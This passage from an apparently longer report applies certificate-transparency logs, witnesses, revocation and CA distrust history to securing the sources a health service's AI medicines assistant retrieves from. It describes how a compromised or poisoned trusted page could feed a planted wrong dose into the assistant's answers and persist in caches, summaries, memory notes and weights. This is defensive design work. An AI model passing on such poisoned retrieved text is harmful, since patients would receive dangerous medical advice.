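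Independent witnesses can close this gap. A witness stores the last tree head it signed for a log. When the log publishes a new one, the witness requests a consistency proof and adds its signature only if the proof is correct, as Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains. Readers accept a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The protection depends on how many witnesses must sign. If a reader requires signatures from *k* of *n* witnesses, any two groups of *k* share at least 2*k* − *n* members. With three of five, the groups share at least one witness, so the operator could get two conflicting versions accepted only if a dishonest witness signed both. With four of five, the operator would need three dishonest witnesses, but readers could not accept new tree heads if two witnesses were offline. With two of five, the operator could have a separate pair sign each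 version, and no witness would have to cheat.

Chrome's policy does not require witness signatures. Witnesses also have weaknesses. Someone who stole a witness's key would be hard to catch, because witnesses keep no history of what they have signed. Transparency.dev's *Hardening witnesses with confidential computing* describes specialised hardware that protects the key. A witness also checks only that the log is consistent, so it would sign for a log full of false certificates as long as nobody had altered earlier entries. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often check how a log operates but forget that somebody also has to read the entries.

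### A log for the 40 sources

Laurie and colleagues note that the same technique can record any kind of data, as long as the log has rules about what it accepts. The health service could use it to record the decisions that determine which text reaches its assistant.

| Event | What the public log records | What the service keeps private |
|---|---|---|
| Staff add a source | Web address, scope, reason, date of review and expiry date | The reviewers' names and notes |
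| Staff change a scope | The old and new scope, and the reason | Correspondence with the source |
| Staff remove a source | The time and a general reason, such as "wrong dose" or "change of owner" | Details of any security weakness that is still open |
| A page's text changes | Page address, time and a hash of the new text | The text itself |
| The assistant answers a question | Only one hash a day, covering all the answers | The question, the answer and the passages used |

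Scope changes need their own log entries because they can matter more than additions. If somebody widened the arthritis charity's scope to include doses, the list would still show the same 40 sources. Entries also need reasons, because a service could drop a source for criticising it as easily as for giving bad advice, and an outsider couldn't tell which from the removal alone.

A hash lets the service commit to a page's text without republishing it. If a patient later complains about an answer from a hospital page that has since changed, the service can produce its stored copy, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. Like the hashes of approved passages, this works only for pages that the service fetches itself.

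The log will constrain the service only if the assistant's software refuses to use any list that has not been logged. Otherwise logging is voluntary, as it was for Fina. Before the software accepts an added source or a wider scope, it should check an inclusion proof and the signatures of three of five witnesses. Removals should take effect immediately and be logged within about an hour, so that a log outage does not keep a dangerous page in use.

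Since nobody can delete an entry, the service has to decide what to keep private before it publishes anything. Patients' questions must never go into the public log. Hashing them is not enough, because an outsider could hash "can I take ibuprofen with warfarin" and look for a match. The service should add a long random value to each record before hashing it and keep that value secret. It can then build a private hash tree of the day's 10,000 answers and publish only the top hash. If a regulator investigates an answer, the service can show the record and a proof of 14 hashes that the record was in that day's tree. This proves that the service has not changed the record since publishing the top hash, but not that the record was accurate to begin with.

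Some entries would help attackers if they appeared too soon. For example, "Narrowed because the charity has abandoned a subdomain" would prompt attackers to look for that subdomain. The service can immediately publish a hash of the full reason, again with a random value added, and release the reason when the charity has fixed the problem. It should set a deadline for the release, say 90 days, so that it can't keep an embarrassing reason secret forever.

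### Who reads the log, and how many alerts they get

Reading all the certificate logs is expensive. Ayer's company, SSLMate, keeps a 51-terabyte database to do it, according to agwa.name's *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*. The health service's log would be tiny. If the 40 sources changed, say, a combined 6,000 pages a month, the log would gain 72,000 page entries a year, and their hashes would take up about 2.3 megabytes. Anyone could read it on a laptop, but someone would need a reason to. Educated Guesswork (2023) illustrates the danger of certificate logs going unread with a picture of writing on the moon that nobody is looking at.

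The sources themselves would be the best monitors. Solomon made this argument about certificates, since a site's owner knows which ones it ordered. The regulator likewise knows which leaflets it published today. If the log contains a hash for a regulator's page that matches none of its leaflets, an intruder may have changed the page, or somebody may have diverted the health service's traffic. A small charity may not have the staff to check, so the service should get at least one outside body, such as a pharmacists' association, to agree to read every addition, removal and scope change. There would be only a few hundred of these a year.

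Page changes are harder, because there are so many and almost all are harmless. Suppose one of the 6,000 changes each month is a real problem, such as a planted dose. Software catches it 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. That produces about 60 false alarms and 0.9 real alerts a month on average, so only about 1.5 per cent of alerts are real. At five minutes each, a pharmacist could review them all in about five hours a month. The greater risk is that the pharmacist stops looking carefully after dozens of false alarms in a row.

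Screening out routine changes first, as Cloudflare did, helps a great deal if the screening never removes the real problem.

| Approach | Changes left to check | False alarms a month | Real problems caught | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 6,000 | 60 | 90% | 1.5% |
| Screen out 95% of changes, never the real problem | 300 | 3 | 90% | 23% |
| Screen out 95% of changes, and the real problem half the time | 300 | 3 | 45% | 13% |

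In the last row, the alerts look almost nine times better than with no screening, but the service misses more than half of the real problems. Staff would see only the shorter, more useful list of alerts, so to find out what the screening hides, they would have to plant test changes, such as an altered dose on a copy of a page, and count how many got through.

The definition of "routine" must therefore be one that an attacker cannot satisfy. Cloudflare's filter meets this test because it depends on a key that Cloudflare recorded in advance. A rule that ignores small edits would fail, since changing 5 mg to 50 mg adds only one character. The health service could ignore changes to menus and page layout if it removes these before the model sees the text. It could also ask each publisher to send hashes of new pages in advance, from a system separate from the publisher's website. An intruder who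 controlled only the website could not send a matching hash, so the change would still raise an alert.

### Whether source scores need a blockchain

Two recent proposals would record how reliable each source is on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single operator controls it. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps a score for each source on the Ethereum blockchain. The score rises when the source contributes to a correct answer and falls when it contributes to a wrong one. The assistant then prefers sources with higher scores.

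The researchers tested this with six simulated sources that held Wikipedia text, some of it deliberately corrupted. When all six covered the same documents, scoring raised the accuracy of a small Llama model from 31 per cent to between 43 and 50 per cent, depending on the method. When each source held different documents, accuracy rose only from 29 per cent to between 30 and 31 per cent. Medical sources are closer to the second case, because a charity and a regulator cover different subjects. The comparison system had no scores, so the gains came from scoring, and an ordinary database holding the same scores would have produced the same answers.

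The blockchain preserves a history of scores that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. But the assistant's operator calculates each new score. The program on the blockchain checks the signatures of the sources involved but doesn't recalculate the score. A dishonest operator could therefore submit false scores, although outsiders could see them and try to reproduce them. Patients' feedback is also a poor guide to whether a dose is right.

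Cost and privacy are more serious obstacles. At October 2025 prices, updating the scores of five sources cost about 7.7 cents. If the health service did this for each of its 10,000 daily questions, it would pay about $766 a day, or $280,000 a year. The transaction also includes the text of the question, so patients' medical questions would become permanently public, which a health service could not accept.

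The August 2026 proposal, *TrustRAG*, protects privacy better. Patients' questions never go onto the blockchain, and the experts who score documents vote in secret, so that nobody can bribe or punish them for a particular score. Scoring happens once, when a document enters the collection, instead of after every question. *TrustRAG* claims that outsiders can detect tampering, but not that the system will prevent it or stay available. The evaluation measured how long the cryptography took on a laptop with a simulated blockchain, but not whether the scores made answers more accurate.

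*TrustRAG* also describes a simpler earlier scheme, in which a single signer approves a collection of documents and the system attaches a hash-tree proof to each passage. If a proof fails, the system does not use the passage. Relying on a single signer is a weakness, but witnesses could stop the signer from showing different collections to different people.

A blockchain is most useful when many parties need to write to a shared record and none of them will let another run it. Several countries' health services might be in that position if they shared one list, but a single health service is responsible for its own. Outsiders mainly need to know that it has not rewritten the history or shown them a different version from the one others see. A log with witnesses lets them check both at little cost. Those who still want a blockchain can use it as an additional witness, as *Witnessing Sigstore's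 transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* does for a log of software signatures. The health service would publish one tree head a day. If each cost about as much as the cheapest score update that Lu and colleagues measured, 2.6 cents, the bill would be under $10 a year.

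## Withdrawing trust quickly

A public log can show that a listed page is no longer trustworthy, but patients keep getting its advice until the assistant stops using it. Revocation means withdrawing trust from a certificate, credential or source before it expires. Certificate authorities have revoked certificates for decades, but browsers have often accepted them anyway.

### Published lists and live queries

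An authority cannot take back a certificate, because the site and anyone who has visited it may hold copies, so it can only announce that browsers should refuse the certificate. The oldest method is a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file with the serial numbers of unexpired certificates the authority has revoked. A browser reads the list's address from the certificate, downloads the list, verifies its signature and looks for the certificate's serial number.

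Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, found that the revocation list for a typical certificate was 51 kilobytes and the largest was 76 megabytes, a lot to download before a page can load. Lists also go out of date. Huston (2026), in *Revocation*, examined one that Let's Encrypt published on 22 April 2026 and that was valid until 1 May, so a browser could keep its copy for nine days and miss every revocation in between.

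The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser check one certificate at a time with the authority, whose server returns a signed reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The reply is small, but waiting for it delays the page, and the query reveals to the authority which site the visitor is opening. The authority also has to run a server that can answer every browser at any hour. Let's Encrypt's servers handled about 340 billion requests a month at the start of 2025. Browsers may reuse a reply for days, so it can be out of date. The reply that Huston examined was valid for a week.

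### Why browsers carried on without an answer

When the status server did not reply, nearly all browsers failed open and loaded the site. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by the Google engineer Adam Langley, explains why. Connections to status servers sometimes fail even when no one is attacking. Hotel Wi-Fi, for example, often shows guests an encrypted login page while blocking everything else, including the status server. A browser that failed closed, refusing to load the page without a reply, would have stopped guests from logging in. If every browser did this, an attacker could take many sites offline by flooding one authority's status server.

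But failing open makes the check useless against the attacker it is meant to stop. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To use a stolen certificate, the attacker must get between the visitor and the site, for instance by running a fake Wi-Fi access point. From there, the attacker can also block the status query, and the browser accepts the revoked certificate when it gets no reply.

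In 2017 Kirk Hall, arguing the certificate authorities' case, asked browser makers to switch revocation checks back on and keep accepting certificates when no reply came. Hall wrote that users would be much safer if 90 per cent of queries got a reply. Markham (2017), in *Certificate lifetimes*, answered for Mozilla with the seat-belt comparison. The weakness in Hall's argument is that an attacker can make sure the victim's query is one of those that get no reply, so the checks would help only against attackers who did not bother to block them. The attackers in Iran let queries through to DigiNotar, but its server was still confirming their certificate, so they had no reason to block it.

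Langley makes an exception for signed files. Someone who emails a signed program to a victim usually can't control the victim's internet connection, so the status query gets through. Similarly, someone who puts a forged leaflet on a website would have to intercept traffic between the health service's servers and the certificate authority to hide that the signing key had been revoked. Live queries are therefore worth making for signed documents, even if the service carries on for a while when a query fails.

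### Status from the site, and Chrome's pushed list

With OCSP stapling, the website fetches a signed status reply from the authority and sends it to each visitor with the certificate. The visitor doesn't have to wait for a second server, and the authority doesn't learn who is visiting. According to a thread on Wikimedia Phabricator, Wikipedia's operator stapled replies for years mainly because Firefox would otherwise have queried the authority about each reader's visit.

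An attacker with a stolen certificate can leave the reply out, and a browser that fails open will accept the certificate. The attacker can also attach a "good" reply from before the revocation and use it until it expires. To guard against omitted replies, a site could request a certificate marked "Must-Staple", which told browsers to insist on a reply, but few sites did. Liu and colleagues found in March 2015 that only about 3 per cent of certificates were hosted entirely on servers that supported stapling. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation*, published after the Heartbleed flaw of 2014, gave 24 per cent, so estimates depend heavily on which sites a survey counts.

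In 2012 Google announced that Chrome would stop making most live queries and would instead receive a list of revoked certificates through its update system. An attacker who wants to hide a revocation from Chrome has to block its updates continuously from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking one query during an attack. Langley wrote in 2014 that the list let Google react quickly to incidents like those at DigiNotar and ANSSI. But Google kept the list small, chose what went on it, and left out most revocations because it considered them administrative.

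### Heartbleed

The largest test of certificate revocation began on 7 April 2014 with the disclosure of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software on many web servers. Anyone could send a vulnerable server a malformed message and get back up to 64 kilobytes of its memory, which might include the site's private key. The server kept no record of the message, so site owners had to assume that someone had stolen the key. They needed to repair the software, get a certificate with a new key, and have the old certificate revoked.

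In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues identified 107,712 exposed certificates belonging to the million most popular websites. By 30 April, owners had replaced 26.7 per cent of them and revoked fewer than 13 per cent. When owners replaced a certificate because of Heartbleed, they failed to revoke the old one in 60 per cent of cases. About a fifth of those old certificates had at least two years left before they expired, during which anyone who had stolen the key could still impersonate the site. In 4 per cent of replacements, the owner reused the same key, so the new certificate gave no protection if that key had been stolen.

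The delay came from people rather than the lists. Authorities had updated 95 per cent of the lists within the previous day, but revocations dropped every weekend. An assistant would have the same weakness if only staff working office hours could withdraw its sources.

Most browsers would have missed the revocations anyway. Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system in 2015. No mobile browser checked for revocation. On desktops, Internet Explorer checked the most, while Firefox ignored published revocation lists and, for ordinary certificates, checked only the website's own certificate. By default, no browser both checked every certificate in the chain and refused the site whenever a status was missing. The revocation list that Google pushed to Chrome contained 0.35 per cent of the 11.5 million revocations the researchers collected. Google usually added an entry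 within a day or two, but it also removed entries early, typically 187 days before the certificate expired.

Site owners had little reason to revoke certificates if browsers did not check for revocation, and infrequent revocation would in turn give browser makers little reason to add the check.

### The complete list in Firefox

Mozilla's *CRLite* describes a way to give every browser the full list of revoked certificates. It relies on Certificate Transparency logs, which record nearly every certificate in existence. Mozilla's servers compare the logged certificates with the authorities' revocation lists and pack the result into two compact filters. The first filter quickly clears most valid certificates but wrongly flags some as revoked. Because Mozilla knows all the logged certificates in advance, it can find these errors and use the second filter to correct them.

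The certificate authorities' full revocation lists total about 300 megabytes. With CRLite, Firefox downloads an average of 300 kilobytes a day and updates every 12 hours. It checks certificates on the user's computer, so there is no query to block and no authority learns which sites the user visits. Mozilla turned on CRLite for all desktop users in Firefox 137, and announced that Firefox 142 would stop OCSP queries for ordinary certificates. By Mozilla's count, Chrome's list held about 35,000 of the four million current revocations, or roughly 1 per cent. Mozilla argues that leaving out "administrative" revocations is unsafe, because about half of all revocations give no reason and some of those probably involve stolen keys.

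Huston's own test is less reassuring. In April 2026 Huston got a certificate from Let's Encrypt, revoked it the same day and waited 48 hours. Let's Encrypt's published list showed the revocation, but Firefox, Chrome and Safari still opened the site as normal. Chrome's result is unsurprising because its list is so selective. Firefox's result conflicts with Mozilla's description, and Huston found no explanation. One certificate can't show how often Firefox misses a revocation, but the health service could usefully copy the method by listing a test site, withdrawing it, and seeing how long the assistant keeps quoting it.

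### Letting certificates expire sooner

Revoking a certificate works only if the browser learns of it, so an attacker benefits from blocking the notice. Expiry requires no notice because the browser compares the date in the certificate with its own clock. Once the certificate expires, an attacker has to obtain a new one to continue. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) uses this difference to justify shorter certificate lifetimes. It adds that revocation does not always happen as expected, even when the rules set a deadline.

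The ballot passed in April 2025 with 25 certificate authorities in favour and five abstaining. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted for it. Under the schedule in *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025), the maximum certificate lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026. It will fall to 100 on 15 March 2027 and to 47 on 15 March 2029. DigiCert keeps one day below each limit and has issued certificates for at most 199 days since February 2026.

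Let's Encrypt has gone further by letting any site, since January 2026, choose a certificate that lasts 160 hours, or a little under seven days. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, gives the unreliability of revocation as a main reason for offering these certificates. They expire sooner than the nine-day revocation list that Huston examined, so revoking one would often make no difference. Let's Encrypt's default certificates still last 90 days, but according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, it will cut its maximum to 45 days by February 2028.

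Certificate authorities are meanwhile dropping live status queries, which use the protocol OCSP. The CA/Browser Forum made OCSP optional for authorities in August 2023. ISRG, the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, announced in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* that Must-Staple requests would stop working by 7 May 2025 and that the OCSP service would close on 6 August. Google's certificate authority put off removing OCSP until 1 May 2026 because customers needed more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

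Huston doubts that the new limits achieve much, because attackers now do their damage within minutes or hours, so a stolen key is almost as useful for 45 days as for 90. This criticism is fair for the 47-day limit but weaker for the 160-hour certificates, which end an attack that would otherwise continue for months. Neither helps if the attacker still controls the site and can renew the certificate.

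The other objection is that frequent renewal makes the authority's uptime critical. A site that renews a 160-hour certificate halfway through its life has 80 hours left if renewal fails. The two-and-a-half-hour stoppage at Let's Encrypt in May 2026 would not have affected it, but a four-day outage would take it offline, along with every other site on the same schedule. The site also must renew about 110 times a year, compared with six for a 90-day certificate renewed every 60 days, so any fault in its own renewal software shows up sooner. Let's Encrypt has kept the short certificates optional because many site owners have not fully automated renewal.

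### Where a delisted page survives

Suppose the health service finds the hospital page that tells arthritis patients to take methotrexate every day, and removes the hospital from its allowlist. The search tool stops returning the hospital's pages, starting with the next question. But the assistant may still read saved copies of the page's text without checking the allowlist.

Software often keeps copies of fetched pages in a cache to save time. If the health service runs the cache and records each copy's address, it can delete every copy that came from the hospital. It can't empty a cache that belongs to the AI provider, such as the one behind Anthropic's fetch tool, so the service's own software has to reject the hospital's pages whenever the tool returns them. A retrieved passage also stays in the model's context for the rest of a conversation, so a patient who asked about methotrexate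 in the morning could get the same bad advice in the afternoon. The service should remove the passage from open conversations or end those conversations.

A search index stores the text of each passage and usually an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Staff need to delete both from every copy of the index. Some databases only mark an entry as deleted and remove it later, so the service should search for sentences from the deleted page and confirm nothing comes back. This search may also find the text under another source's name, for example if a charity on the list copied the hospital's page. Backups need care too, because restoring last week's index would bring the page back.

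To save money, the service might save its answers to common questions or a short summary of each source. A summary may repeat the hospital's wrong dose in different words, so a text search will miss it. The service can find it dependably only if the software recorded which passages went into each summary. If the service holds 2,000 saved answers and each draws on three of the 40 sources, chosen evenly, about 150 will have used the hospital. The service can delete just those 150 if it has records; otherwise it has to delete all 2,000, or at least every answer saved since the page became wrong. Summaries made from other summaries need the same treatment.

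Some assistants save notes about a user to read in later conversations. A note might read "takes methotrexate daily" without showing whether the patient said so or the assistant took it from the hospital's page. Deleting every note would also lose the patient's allergies, so each note should record its source, and the assistant should keep what patients report separate from what it read. If older notes have no source, a pharmacist will have to read the ones that mention the medicine. Deleting a note also won't undo anything the assistant has already done because of it, such as setting a daily reminder.

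If the health service trained its own version of the model on the collection, or on past answers, the wrong dose may have become part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The weights have no separate entry to delete, but the service can go back to a version saved before that training, or train again without the hospital's text. Extra training can make the wrong answer less likely, but it is hard to prove that a differently worded question won't produce it. The provider's original model may also have learned the dose from the page on the public web, and the service can't withdraw that. The service can reduce the problem by training its version only on tone and layout, and leaving doses to retrieval.

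The service can't take back advice that patients have already read. Investigators will need the page and the affected answers, so the service should keep one locked copy that the assistant can't search.

Purging takes time and may miss something, so the service also needs a check at the moment of use. Removing the hospital's hashes from the signed list of approved passages blocks exact copies in every cache and index at once. Summaries and notes have different hashes, so the software must check their recorded sources instead. As with Firefox's CRLite, the list of withdrawn sources should be stored on the assistant's own servers and updated often, so that nobody can bypass the check by blocking a query. If that list is more than a day old, the assistant should stop answering questions about doses.

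### Counting the affected answers

The exposure window is the time from when a source goes bad until the system's answers stop using it. Suppose 50 answers a day draw on the hospital's page, and the service takes five days to notice the problem and one more to delist the hospital. If cached copies last another 30 days, the window is 36 days and 36 × 50 = 1,800 answers are affected. If the service purges the copies when it delists the hospital, the window is six days and 300 answers are affected.

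| Time to notice | Time to delist | Cached copies | Answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1 day | Last 30 days more | 1,800 |
| 1 day | 1 day | Last 30 days more | 1,600 |
| 5 days | 1 day | Purged on delisting | 300 |
| 1 day | 1 day | Purged on delisting | 100 |
| 1 day | 1 hour | Purged on delisting | 52 |

Noticing the problem four days sooner prevents 200 affected answers whether or not the service purges its copies. That is a ninth of the total without purging and two-thirds with it. A service that can't purge its copies should build that ability before it spends money on faster detection.

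The estimate of 1,800 affected answers assumes that every answer uses the bad text from the first day and that every copy lasts a full 30 days after delisting. But a cache delays bad text as well as corrections. Suppose the hospital's pages all go bad at once and the cache refreshes each one every 30 days, on different dates. After six days, only a fifth of the copies contain bad text. About 300 answers are then affected without purging, and 30 with it.

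Purging only some of the stores can leave most of the harm in place. Suppose ten of the 50 daily answers come from saved answers that last 90 days, and staff purge everything else. Over those 90 days, the ten a day add 900 answers to the 300.

To find which past answers were affected, the service needs to know when the page became unreliable. The log of page changes supplies a date, and the private records of each day's answers show which ones used the page after that. Staff can contact patients who were logged in. If the date is unknown, the service has to check every answer that used the page since a pharmacist last reviewed it. Nikon similarly went back to the launch of its camera feature and withdrew every certificate issued since then.

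### Expiry dates and repeated checks

An expiry date on a listing helps only if renewal repeats the checks. Certificates have the same problem. In 2019 several browser makers told the CA/Browser Forum that reusing old domain checks was a substantial security risk. An authority could rely on a check up to 398 days old when it signed a certificate that lasted another 398 days, so the check behind a valid certificate could be 796 days old. Cutting the certificate lifetime to 47 days alone would reduce the maximum age only to 445 days. The 2025 ballot also cuts the reuse period for domain checks to ten days by March 2029, which reduces the maximum to 57 days.

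Suppose a hospital's page becomes unreliable in a way that daily monitoring misses, and 50 answers a day use it. If a pharmacist reviews the listing every year and always finds such faults, the page will stay in use for half a year on average, affecting about 9,100 answers. A monthly review would cut that to about 760. If each review has only a 50% chance of finding the fault, both figures triple. If staff renew the listing by clicking a button without checking the page, it will affect 18,250 answers a year for as long as they keep renewing it.

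One full review of all 40 sites takes 80 working days, so monthly full reviews would take too much work. The service can instead set a maximum age for each check, as the ballot does for domain checks. The limit might be a day for automatic checks and a year for ownership and funding. The renewal software should refuse to extend any listing with a check that is too old. A pharmacist should also read changed pages about doses before the assistant uses them.

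Short listings make the assistant depend on the checking software's uptime again. If every listing lasted one day and the software failed overnight, the assistant would have no sources in the morning. If listings last seven days and the software renews them daily, staff have six days to repair it. The software should suspend a source at once if a check fails, for example because the owner has changed. If a check can't run because a lookup service doesn't reply, the software should leave the current expiry date in place. An attacker who can block the lookup could then keep a compromised source listed for up to seven days, so for sources used to confirm doses, the service should alert staff on the first day and have someone confirm the source by telephone.

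## Replacing a source that many people depend on

The medicines assistant loses only a few answers if it suspends a small charity, but if it suspends the regulator, it loses a source that can vouch for every subject it covers. Browser makers face the same problem with a large certificate authority. Removing it triggers warnings for everyone who visits a site that uses its certificates, although the site's owner did nothing wrong, but until they remove it, an authority they no longer trust can issue certificates for any site on the web. DigiNotar was small, yet the Dutch state's reliance on it still delayed a Windows update by a week. Symantec was far larger, and removing it took 19 months.

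### Symantec

Symantec had acquired some of the first certificate authorities, including VeriSign, Thawte and Equifax. In January 2015 it accounted for more than 30 per cent of valid certificates, and in early 2017 its certificates made up 42 per cent of the certificate checks in Firefox. Google used this Firefox figure from Mozilla because Chrome did not record which authorities its users relied on. Google warned that the figure overstated the likely disruption because it gave more weight to busy sites with automated certificates.

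Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* lists Symantec's failings since 2009, and Symantec checked the list for accuracy. Between 2009 and 2015, Symantec issued test certificates for domains it did not control, including one for www.google.com, and it eventually dismissed three employees. It also gave the bank UniCredit an intermediate certificate with no limit on which sites the bank could sign for. UniCredit persistently issued faulty certificates and lacked a proper audit. It agreed to stop issuing certificates but then issued one more, and Symantec revoked the intermediate in October 2016.

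On 19 January 2017, a post on a Mozilla mailing list reported another set of suspicious certificates. They came from CrossCert, a Korean company and one of four partners that could issue certificates under Symantec's intermediates. CrossCert's staff had overridden warnings in Symantec's system, and nobody at Symantec reviewed the overrides. Symantec supervised its partners mainly by reading their audits. But CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, and another partner's audit described untrained staff and an insecure network. Mozilla concluded that only luck had kept the other partners from repeating CrossCert's mistakes.

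Investigators confirmed 127 wrongly issued certificates with demonstrable faults, while Google put the number at 30,000 or more. Symantec called Google's figure exaggerated, and CircleID (2017) reported that Symantec strongly objected to Google's plans. The 30,000 were roughly all the certificates that four Symantec partners had issued. One of those partners, CrossCert, had records too incomplete to show that it had checked its applicants properly. The larger number matters more for a browser, because it can't rely on a certificate if nobody can tell whether the applicant was checked.

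### Nineteen months to remove one authority

Google did not want to remove Symantec at once. Site owners would have had to pick a new authority in a hurry, and visitors would have seen so many warnings that they might have learned to ignore them. If only one browser had acted, people would have blamed the browser. Some owners also needed Symantec's old roots, because older devices recognised few others.

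Google's first plan, in March 2017, would have cut the maximum lifetime Chrome accepted for Symantec certificates from 33 months to nine, in steps. New certificates could last only nine months, so that any later removal could finish within that time. Developers found the schedule confusing. One pointed out that it was not gradual for any single site, which would work normally until one Chrome release broke it, and suggested warnings that grew more severe with each release. Google answered that private data, such as login cookies, would still travel over the suspect connections in the meantime. A site owner complained that Google was hurting "innocent bystanders", and another person replied that trust in an authority is all or nothing.

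By the end of July the browser makers had agreed on simpler dates. Gerv (2017), writing for Mozilla, asked whether Firefox should act before Chrome, but noted that Firefox would then be the first to risk breaking sites. Mozilla accepted Google's dates, which Google set out in *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017).

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2017 | DigiCert's systems take over issuing, and Chrome will not trust anything that Symantec's old systems issue after this date |
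| April 2018 | Chrome 66 rejects Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016 |
| October 2018 | Chrome 70 rejects everything that the old systems issued |

The plan used the June 2016 date because Chrome had required Symantec to put all certificates issued from then on in public logs, where outsiders could inspect them. It exempted a few intermediates beneath Symantec's roots that were run by other companies and audited independently. By Mozilla's account, Google and Apple were the only outside companies left in Symantec's programme for such intermediates.

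Symantec could have rebuilt its systems under this plan, but it chose to sell the certificate business to DigiCert. Customers could replace their certificates for free, but many did not. In December 2017, the security company Rapid7 (2017) counted about 7.3 million unexpired certificates from Symantec's three main brands, and about 525,000 certificates that would fail at the first cut-off. In July 2018, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use*, 3.5 per cent of the million most popular sites still had a certificate that browsers were about to reject. Rowley (2018), in *Majority of Companies Prepared for Upcoming Chrome 70 Distrust*, gave DigiCert's own estimate for September as 1 to 2 per cent.

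Mozilla then postponed its last step by one release because well over 1 per cent of the top million sites had still not switched, though it admitted that waiting carried a risk (*Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust*, 2018). Google went ahead that month, releasing the change to a small percentage of Chrome users first and to the rest over several weeks (*Distrust of the Symantec PKI*, 2018). The owners of the last sites to switch had probably not heard about the deadline, and only a visible warning was likely to reach them.

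### Entrust and the cut-off by logged date

Chrome used a gentler method on Entrust, a certificate authority that had suffered no dramatic breach. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. Chrome would refuse certificates that Entrust issued after 11 November 2024, but would accept earlier ones until they expired. Certificates could then last at most 398 days, so the last of the accepted ones would expire by mid-December 2025 without Chrome having to break any site.

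Apple's cut-off was 15 November and Mozilla's was 30 November, according to DigiCert, which was competing for Entrust's customers. Entrust's chief executive wrote in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (Wilkinson, 2024) that the company was disappointed but understood what had led to the decision. Cloudflare reported that Entrust kept serving its customers by supplying certificates through another authority, SSL.com.

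The new method also uses a more reliable date. In 2018 Chrome used the start date that Symantec had written into each certificate, which an authority can falsify. Mozilla's list records one backdated Symantec certificate, though backdating broke no rule in that case. For Entrust, Chrome used the date on the promise from a public log, which the authority does not control.

Chrome repeated the method in 2025 with Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), Google announced the decision on 30 May and Chrome refused certificates logged after 31 July. Shorter certificate lifetimes make this kind of removal faster, since the old certificates expire within 200 days under the present limit and will expire within 47 days under the 2029 limit.

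### eMudhra's guessable keys

A cut-off date suits an authority that has become careless, but it offers little protection when an attacker may already have a private key. On 17 October 2026, a researcher called Wayne told browser makers that the Indian authority eMudhra had generated the keys for eight intermediates with almost no randomness. Anyone could work out the private keys and impersonate any website. To prove it, Wayne used each of the eight keys to sign the message "We have a problem here".

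Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* reports that Mozilla received the warning at 20:06 and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Chrome blocked them the same day. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome blocked the keys themselves, and so every certificate containing them. This mattered because another authority, Sectigo, had cross-signed some of the intermediates. Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October.

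Other software took longer, because much of it never reads lists of revoked certificates. Jackson's site, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), listed separate updates for Ubuntu, Go, Python and others, some of them still pending. macOS blocked the intermediates, but its built-in command-line download tool did not. Mozilla removed the root above the intermediates to protect software that copies its root store, and warned that users of that software would be unable to reach some servers until those servers changed certificates. Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), its public record of the incident, links to reports that two Indian government sites would not load.

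No cut-off date could have spared these sites. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported that the certificates had been public for about 18 months before anyone noticed the flaw. That is longer than any website certificate may last, so every certificate then in use from those intermediates was issued when an attacker could also have been signing. In November, eight more eMudhra intermediates were revoked and Microsoft withdrew its trust.

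eMudhra (2026) announced on 22 October that it would leave the web certificate business. It still had one other root in Chrome, with no known bad keys, but it did not convince Google that the problem stopped at the keys already found. Google's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* therefore applied a cut-off by logged date to that root. One authority thus received both treatments: an immediate block for keys that were known to be unsafe, and a gradual removal where there was only doubt.

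A removal can also affect authorities that have made no mistake. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, announced that Chrome intends to reject every authority key of the common ECDSA P-256 type from 15 March 2027. Pogorelec's *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026) explains that a powerful enough quantum computer could forge signatures. The change covers existing certificates, so owners have 102 days to check every authority key in their chain and replace the certificate if one is affected. Few are likely to have done this before. Slashdot's *As eMudhra Exits Cert Business, Users Face New PKI Trust Decisions* (2026) quotes InfoWorld's view that many organisations rarely examine their dependence on such chains.

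### Two mass revocations

Industry rules give a certificate authority 24 hours to revoke a certificate if the authority cannot rely on its check of who controls the domain, and five days for many other faults. Two authorities found it hard to meet these deadlines when the certificates belonged to thousands of customers.

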